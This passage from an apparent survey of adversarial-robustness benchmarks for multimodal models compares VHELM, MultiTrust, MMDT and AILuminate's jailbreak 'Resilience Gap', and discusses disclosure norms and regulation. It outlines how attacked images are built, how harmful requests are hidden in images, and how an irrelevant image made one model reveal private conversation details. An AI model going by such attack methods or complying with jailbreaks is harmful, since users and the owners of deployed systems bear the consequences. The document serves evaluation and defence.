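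*RobustBench* (2020), a leaderboard for image classifiers, is a good precedent for this layout. It lists each model's clean and robust accuracy, its architecture, and whether its developers used extra training data. Reports should show both scores because models can rank differently on them, as when the encoder with the best clean retrieval score had the worst score after researchers added a hub text. Differences smaller than the confidence interval shouldn't decide a ranking, especially since harmless changes can reverse the order of two close models.

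### Publish the method and delay the working attacks

Carlini and colleagues recommend releasing the code and the trained models so that other researchers can find mistakes in the test, although publishing attacks can also help attackers. When some members of this team re-examined a group of published defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them.

There is a strong case for publishing test code for public encoders. The weights and the main attack methods are already available, so keeping the code private would hide very little from a skilled attacker.

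Anyone can upload an adversarial photo that already ranks first on a named shopping site, even without understanding how the attack works. Researchers who make such a photo should tell the site's owner before publishing and withhold the photo until the owner has had time to fix the problem. They can still publish the general method and its results on open models.

If a benchmark keeps some attacks private, its authors must be able to generate a new set if the old one leaks. They should show developers only total scores and limit how often developers can submit a model.

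## What current benchmarks, rules and developers already test

Several broad test suites for multimodal language models now include altered images or malicious requests. They mostly check whether a model gives harmful answers, and much less often whether its captions stay accurate under attack. None of the four suites described here tests image-text retrieval.

### Criteria for caption metrics

In their survey of caption metrics, Sarto and colleagues use four tests: correlation with human ratings, choosing the better of two captions, detecting a wrong word, and scoring the longer captions that recent models produce. None of them uses captions optimised to raise a metric's score. The survey's list of open problems doesn't mention such captions either, though it includes the need for harder tests of false details.

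FOIL is the closest test to an adversarial one. It changes one word in a COCO caption so that the caption no longer fits the photo, and a metric passes if it scores the original caption higher. CLIPScore passes 87.2% of the time and FLEUR 96.8%. But CLIPScore failed on 46% of Ahmadi and Agrawal's pairs, in which the wrong caption contained a plausible mistake made by a model. A high FOIL score is therefore weak evidence that a metric will catch harder errors, and even weaker evidence that it will catch errors an attacker has selected.

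The survey also calls a metric robust if its scores change little when captions get longer. When the model IDEFICS-3 wrote captions of 124 words instead of 14, its CIDEr score fell from 62.2 to 8.3, while its score on PAC-S++, a newer version of PAC-S, fell only from 0.710 to 0.697. PAC-S++ may look stable only because, like PAC-S, it ignores the end of a long caption.

### Four broader suites

Tests of multimodal language models are more varied than tests of caption metrics. *VHELM* (2024) combines 21 existing datasets and scores 22 models on nine aspects, including robustness and safety. *MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests 21 models on 32 tasks covering truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends that suite to 30 models under the name MultiTrust-X. *MMDT* (Xu,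 Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers similar topics and also tests image generators.

The fourth suite, AILuminate, comes from the industry consortium MLCommons. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a draft of the suite's jailbreak benchmark. A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model break its safety rules.

| Suite | Relevant tests | Source of the attacks | Main score |
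|---|---|---|---|
| VHELM | Typos, sketches, unusual pictures, harmful requests | Existing datasets, no optimised images | Average win rate against other models |
| MultiTrust | Captions of altered images, jailbreaks | Images optimised on other models | Average of ten sub-scores |
| MMDT | Questions about altered images, hidden harmful requests | Images optimised on other models | Separate scores for each area |
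| AILuminate jailbreak benchmark | Harmful requests in text, or in text with an image | Publicly known jailbreaks | Safety and jailbreak grades, and the gap between them |

Researchers can choose from many other attacks. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) lists 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses, 58 of which involve images or video.

The extra computation is a poor reason to leave a fixed set of attacked images out of a benchmark. VHELM's full run used about 915,000 test items, roughly 42,000 per model. MMDT's 1,948 attacked images would have added about 5% to each model's total. Creating new attacks for each model would take much more computation.

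### Captions and answers under attack

MultiTrust has two tasks that attack captioning directly, with 100 images each. The attacker tries to make the caption wrong in one task, and to make the model describe an object of the attacker's choice in the other. In both, the attacker optimises the images on other models and hopes they transfer to the model being tested.

On the first task, most models' accuracy fell from over 90% to below 20%. On the second, more than half the models named the attacker's object over 50% of the time. With 100 images, the margin of error around a rate of 50% is about 10 percentage points, so the results can't separate similar models, but a drop of 70 points is far too large to be sampling error.

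Two open models, CogVLM and InternVL-Chat, did much better than the other open models in the comparison. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the two models' large and unusual image encoders, which differ from those used to make the attack. They warn that this advantage can disappear if an attacker also uses these encoders to make the attack. The test therefore partly measures how much a model differs from the ones used to make the attack.

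MMDT uses a larger set of attacked images, which Xu and colleagues made in four steps:

1. Generate a picture of one thing, such as a dog, and choose something else as the target.
2. Alter the picture so that a practice model's vector for it moves towards the vector for the target.
3. Keep the picture only if it fools the practice model.
4. Show it to the models under test and ask a question such as "What is in this image?"

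On the attacked images, GPT-4o answered 90.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 91.9% on clean images, and the older GPT-4V fell from 87.1% to 85.3%. The results for these two models don't support Xu and colleagues' description of current models as highly vulnerable to such attacks. GPT-4o got only 53.8% of the questions about spatial relations right, but much of that weakness was probably there before the attack.

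In a separate test with blur, noise, pixelation and painting styles, GPT-4o's performance dropped by about 16%. These ordinary changes seem to have hurt performance more than optimised ones did, although Xu and colleagues also picked the ordinary changes because they had fooled other models. The most likely explanation is that the optimised images transferred badly to GPT-4o. An attack made for GPT-4o could reduce its performance much more.

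A fixed set gives every model the same images and lets anyone repeat the test. But developers can train on a public set. Xu and colleagues plan to keep newly generated attacks private and replace them periodically, which would help prevent this. Fixed attacks also don't adapt to a new model or its defences, and Zhang and colleagues suggest adaptive attacks as future work.

VHELM's robustness tests include typos but no images optimised to mislead the model. The typos lowered scores only slightly. This result is useful for judging everyday use, but it provides almost no evidence about how models handle deliberate attacks.

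### Harmful requests hidden in images

All four suites test whether an image can help a user get a harmful answer, and the choice of scorer may affect the results as much as the choice of model. VHELM uses a dataset that embeds harmful instructions in images, then scores the answers with Perspective API, a classifier for toxic language. The classifier flagged at most 0.3% of answers from any model. A polite explanation of how to commit fraud would probably pass this test, because it isn't insulting or hateful.

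MMDT instead uses a model to judge whether the answer is harmful. It also reports how often the tested model refuses, because a model can accept a request and still give a harmless answer. These are the shares of harmful answers:

| Model | Request written in the image | Part of the request replaced by a picture | Optimised image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0% | 4.1% | 0% | 1.4% |
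| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 11.0% | 6.9% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 90B | 33.1% | 10.8% | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.0% | 20.8% | 22.1% | 21.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 72.1% | 74.6% | 39.5% | 62.1% |

VHELM recorded no toxic answers from GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro. The two suites used different requests, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but their different scorers probably explain much of the gap.

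The table also shows why safety and accuracy under attack need separate scores. GPT-4o was about five points more accurate than GPT-4V on MMDT's altered images, yet it gave harmful answers about six times as often.

Even an image that contains no attack can weaken a model's safeguards. In one MultiTrust task, a model had to avoid revealing private details from earlier in a conversation. LLaVA-NeXT refused to reveal them 51% of the time when the conversation was text only, 26% when Zhang and colleagues added an irrelevant image, and 1.5% when the image was related to the text.

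These suites rely on model judges for many of their scores and justify some of those judges with correlations. MultiTrust reports a correlation of 0.91 between GPT-4, one of its judges, and human ratings on a sample. That is good evidence that GPT-4 judges ordinary answers reliably, but much weaker evidence that it does so for answers produced under attack.

### The Resilience Gap

AILuminate's jailbreak benchmark comes closest to reporting clean and attacked scores side by side. It first measures how often a model gives acceptable answers to a set of risky prompts. It then applies known jailbreaks to the prompts and measures again with the same evaluator. Goel and colleagues define

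Resilience Gap = share of safe answers without jailbreaks − share of safe answers with jailbreaks.

A hypothetical model that gives safe answers to 95% of the prompts normally and 80% under attack has a gap of 15 points. Another that drops from 60% to 55% has a gap of only 5 points, but it is less safe in both conditions. Readers therefore need the grade for each condition as well as the gap, and the benchmark reports all three.

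Using the same evaluator twice makes the comparison fairer, but its errors may not cancel out, since model judges tend to make more mistakes on attacked outputs. AILuminate's original evaluator was deliberately strict because its developers considered missing an unsafe answer worse than raising a false alarm. If the jailbreak evaluator is similarly strict and raises more false alarms under attack, the gap will look larger than it is.

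Two other choices could make the gap look smaller than it is. The benchmark uses widely known jailbreaks, which developers may already have trained their models to resist. Its text prompts also come from AILuminate's practice set, which developers can use while building their models, rather than the hidden set reserved for official safety grades.

MLCommons reports that none of the 39 models it tested had a jailbreak score equal to its safety rating. In the draft version, the image part of the benchmark covered fewer kinds of harm, fewer attacks and fewer models than the text part, and MLCommons still lists bringing it to the same level as a goal.

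A captioning model could get a perfect score on this benchmark and still describe a cracked phone as new, because the benchmark tests for harmful answers and a false product description usually isn't one.

### Overall scores and what they hide

VHELM ranks models by their mean win rate, the chance that a model beats another model picked at random on a given test. A model that beats 14 of the 21 others has a win rate of 67%. If an attack lowered every model's accuracy by 30 points, the win rates would stay the same. Win rates can therefore help a buyer choose between models, but they can't show whether any of them is good enough.

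VHELM also reports a 100% win rate for one version of GPT-4o across its robustness tests. This contradicts its own results, in which that version scored 81.5% on the sketches and unusual pictures, below Gemini 1.5 Flash at 88.6%.

MultiTrust-X scales its results from 0 to 100 and averages ten sub-scores, only one of which covers adversarial robustness. GPT-4V came first overall with 78.3 but scored 55.9 for adversarial robustness. GLM-4v-9B, a small open model, came sixth with 63.9 but scored 70.9 on the same measure. A zero for adversarial robustness would have lowered GPT-4V's overall score by only 5.6 points. The adversarial sub-score also includes attacks on text, so a buyer who cares about captions needs the results of the individual tasks.

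Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between general ability and the overall score, which leaves about half of the variation in models' overall scores unexplained.

MMDT's average scores for attacked images aren't comparable across all models. For most models, the average weights each task by its number of images, so object recognition counts for 55% and spatial relations for 14%. For Amazon's two Nova models, the published averages match a simple mean of the three tasks. This puts Nova Lite at just under 80%, third from last among the models that answer questions about images. With the same weights as the other models, it would score 87.9% and rank second, behind GPT-4o.

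### What developers have disclosed

Outsiders can't run a white-box attack on a closed model, so MultiTrust and MMDT could only test closed models with adversarial images made using other models. A closed model's developer can run the white-box attack, which is a stronger test, so the developer's reports could supply evidence that independent benchmarks can't.

VHELM gives a partial record of the test results that were public in September 2024. It lists which aspects of each of its 22 models had already been tested in benchmark papers, the developer's technical report or the launch announcement. Nearly all the models had results for knowledge, reasoning or visual perception, but only four had results for robustness and two for safety. None of the three GPT-4o versions had results for robustness or safety.

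The list may have missed some tests, and these models are now old. It also counts tests with typos or unusual pictures as robustness tests, so a tick in that column doesn't mean anyone had tried an optimised attack. Google has since published a detailed account of attacks on Gemini that adapt to its defences, but it deals with instructions planted in the material a model reads, which is a different problem from false captions.

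AILuminate's draft results don't help a buyer compare developers. Goel and colleagues tested only models with public weights and reported the results anonymously, which is MLCommons' policy for benchmarks still in development. They planned a full version for early 2026.

### Standards and laws

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to adversarial machine learning, by Vassilev and colleagues, gives developers shared terms for attacks and defences. It is voluntary and sets no minimum score for models.

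ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, covers an organisation's procedures. Goel and colleagues propose using AILuminate within it. Before releasing a model, an organisation would set the largest Resilience Gap it accepts for each kind of harm. It would test again after a model update or when a new class of attack appears, and keep the benchmark version, evaluator settings, prompts, responses and hardware details for auditors.

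Such records would make a test much easier to check and repeat. But under this proposal the organisation chooses its own limit, so a company that accepts a gap of 40 points could follow the procedure and still release a fragile model.

The European Union's AI Act is more specific about attacks. Article 15 calls for high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring, education and law enforcement, to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make a model err.

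Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Their developers must carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce those risks. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

An ordinary shop that uses a small public encoder for photo search would usually fall outside both articles, so it is mostly up to the shop whether anyone tests that search for hub images.
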